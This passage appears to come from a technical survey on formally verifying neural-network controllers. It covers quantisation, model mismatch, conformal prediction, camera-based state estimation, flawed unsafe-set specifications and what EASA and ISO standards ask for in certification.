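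Code was generated for one cruise controller only under the stricter allowance, although that code also satisfies the looser one. The run with the looser allowance probably failed because Harikishan used different bit settings in the two runs. A car that must gather momentum to climb a hill was proved safe only under the stricter allowance. In its equations, a command error of 0.001 changes the speed by 0.0000015 per second, compared with a permitted range of ±0.07, so the other proof probably failed because of growing over-approximation rather than a real danger. The two double pendulums passed, but each started from a single state, which is a much easier problem than the competition's.

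Verifiers can also analyse the rounded network directly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verifying fixed-point networks is NP-complete when linear constraints describe the inputs and outputs, as it is for real-valued networks. It is PSPACE-complete, and so probably harder, when the property can refer to individual bits. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) avoids exact analysis by enclosing each rounding step between two parallel lines, much as linear relaxation encloses a ReLU.

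### A plant that differs from its model

Worn tyres, a heavier load or stronger wind can change the plant's equation or push the disturbance past its assumed maximum. In the limited-actuator example, raising the maximum disturbance from 0.05 to 0.06 shrinks the largest invariant interval from 0.9 to 0.8 on either side of the target. Raising the plant's growth factor from 1.1 to 1.12 instead shrinks it to 0.75. Such differences matter on real hardware too. In Seidel and colleagues' Furuta pendulum experiments, the rod sometimes fell even though the controller was provably stable for the linear model.

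Engineers can estimate the model from measurements. One approach keeps every model consistent with the data and an assumed limit on the disturbance, then computes a reachable set that covers them all. Suppose the growth factor is unknown, and the plant moves from 0.5 to 0.55 without a command. If the disturbance is at most 0.05, the factor must lie between 1.0 and 1.2. A second measured move, from 1 to 1.1, narrows the range to between 1.05 and 1.15.

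The result still depends on the assumed limit of 0.05. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that engineers choose this limit from data or by judgement, and that the guarantee fails if a single disturbance exceeds it. Some random disturbances have no maximum. More data may not help. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) finds that the amount of data matters less than what the data leave undetermined. For example, an engineer cannot learn how strongly the plant responds to a command from a thousand measurements taken while the actuator is idle.

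Conformal prediction replaces the assumed limit with a statistical one. An engineer who has recorded 99 prediction errors can take the 95th smallest as the bound, and the next error will exceed it with probability at most 5%. This guarantee requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new controller can break this condition by steering the plant into states that the old data rarely covered. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* reduces this problem by calibrating the prediction errors of a fitted model instead of the reachable sets. The controller then affects the calibrated errors only through the model's inaccuracy.

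A bound for one period also doesn't cover a whole run. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that errors in successive periods can be correlated, but that the sum of the failure probabilities of all periods is still a valid bound. To keep that sum to 5% over 50 periods, each period may contribute only 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration runs.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) calls the resulting guarantee marginal, meaning that it is an average over all conditions. Suppose a car's error stays within the bound 99% of the time on dry roads but only 60% of the time on ice. If a tenth of the data comes from icy roads, the overall figure is about 95%. Equalised coverage requires the same percentage within each group, here dry roads and icy roads. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive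 Road Vehicles* (2026) prefers conformal prediction to reachability for use on the road, because its vehicle needs a ten-dimensional nonlinear model and reachability would take too long to compute.

### A state estimated from camera images

Most of the proofs assume the controller receives either the exact state or a measurement with a known maximum error. A network that estimates the state from camera images has no known maximum error. In the two-ReLU loop, the interval [−0.8, 0.8] stays invariant for measurement errors of up to about 0.64, but a single estimate that is off by 1.3 moves the plant from its target past the safe limit of 1.

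*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) combines the camera, the estimator, the controller and the plant into one system whose only inputs are disturbances and estimation errors. For each state, the method computes the smallest margin from the unsafe set that these inputs can force within the time horizon, and the state is safe if that margin is positive. The computation works backwards in time over a grid. If the controller is a neural network, α,β-CROWN first bounds its commands over all the estimates that each true state could produce.

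Lin and colleagues first test their method on an aircraft that follows a runway's centreline at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of it. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from simulated camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. They measured the network's errors on a test set and proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds if the errors stay within a bound that covers 99.68% of those observed. With a bound that covers 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, but controllers with other settings were.

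The remaining 0.32% is about one image in 312, which would be one every 31 seconds at ten images per second. A single bad image may do little harm, because the aircraft travels only half a metre before the next one and the proof already assumes the worst permitted error at every moment. But fog or glare could cause many large errors in a row, and neither the test set nor the proof limits their size.

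The second test uses a rover whose position estimate drifts by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction while its headlights are off. Switching them on resets the error but uses energy. For each state, the method computed how long the rover can safely drive with the headlights off, so they come on only when needed. It also found many unsafe states that random testing missed, even with 10,000 runs from each grid point.

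On a simpler version of the rover problem, the tool NNV computed unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's. NNV enclosed its sets in a box after every step, which causes the wrapping effect, so a tool with better-suited sets might come closer. The grid method approximates the margins numerically, so a very small positive margin is not strictly a proof. With 100 points per axis, it already needs 100 million points to cover the rover's three state variables and time.

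Lin and colleagues represent the camera only by a bound on its error. To include images in the analysis, some researchers train a second network to generate the image the camera would capture in each state, then verify both networks together. The proof then covers only images the generator can produce. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, use a flight simulator instead. For the same taxiing task, they sample images at three times of day and two kinds of weather, and train a network to approximate the set of states from which the aircraft will leave the runway.

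Images from those states are then used to train a failure detector, which hands control to a fallback controller when it detects danger. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this detector outperforms those that flag only large prediction errors or high uncertainty, because many perception errors have no serious consequences. Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee on the share of failures the detector catches. The guarantee applies only to images like those from the simulator, so it would not cover a real runway in snow.

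### An unsafe set that misses the hazard

A proof cannot show that its unsafe set is the right one. In the taxiing example, the aircraft counts as unsafe when its reference point is at least 10 metres from the centreline. If its main wheels are 3.5 metres apart and the pavement ends at 10 metres, one wheel leaves the pavement once that point is more than 8.25 metres out. The unsafe set also does not include collisions with other aircraft or vehicles, so the proof would still hold if a vehicle were parked on the centreline.

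A small slip in wording can change which states belong to the unsafe set. Teuber and colleagues describe a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally "or" 100 feet vertically. Taken literally, this includes any two aircraft at the same altitude, however far apart they are horizontally. The usual definition requires both conditions.

A specification can also be satisfied trivially. In the logic that Teuber and colleagues use, a property holds if it is true after every run of the controller. If an envelope permits no command in some state, the controller has no run from that state, so the property holds automatically, even though a real machine would have no safe command to send. Their robustness check with all errors set to zero detects this problem, because it requires a safe command in every state the proof covers. Their cruise-control specification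 also requires the car not to fall too far behind, since a parked car would otherwise satisfy it.

A proof that individual networks are safe does not necessarily extend to the whole system. The collision-avoidance system in the study consists of several networks, each for a different current instruction to the pilot. The two networks in the table are safe, but earlier work found the full combination unsafe.

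### What certification bodies ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on a general framework. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's summary of the first proposal describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act, but it does not name reachability analysis or any other proof method.

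EASA has also published guidance as concept papers. The second issue covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, and the proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning and a higher level of automation. At a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented both the 2025 proposal and the proposed third issue as central to its approach.

EASA and Collins Aerospace found in *IPC Project ForMuLA* that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, which are objectives in the second concept paper. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings for maintenance on the ground. That demonstration is much closer to analyzing a network's output over a set of inputs than to proving something about a control loop. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based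 Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that regulators set objectives but give no guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet them. A developer could therefore submit a reachability proof, but cannot know in advance how much weight regulators would give it.

Outside aviation, a draft ISO/IEC testing standard recommends formal verification for safety-critical AI and lists theorem proving, model checking and symbolic analysis as methods. The draft covers AI in general, not vehicles specifically.

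For timing, the older software standards still apply. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls for an upper estimate of execution time, and DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, calls for a review of worst-case execution timing. A weakly-hard argument needs the same estimates, but neither standard sets out an (m,K) constraint as a form of evidence. A developer relying on one would have to persuade the assessor that the permitted misses are harmless, using a proof about the plant that the timing requirements do not call for.
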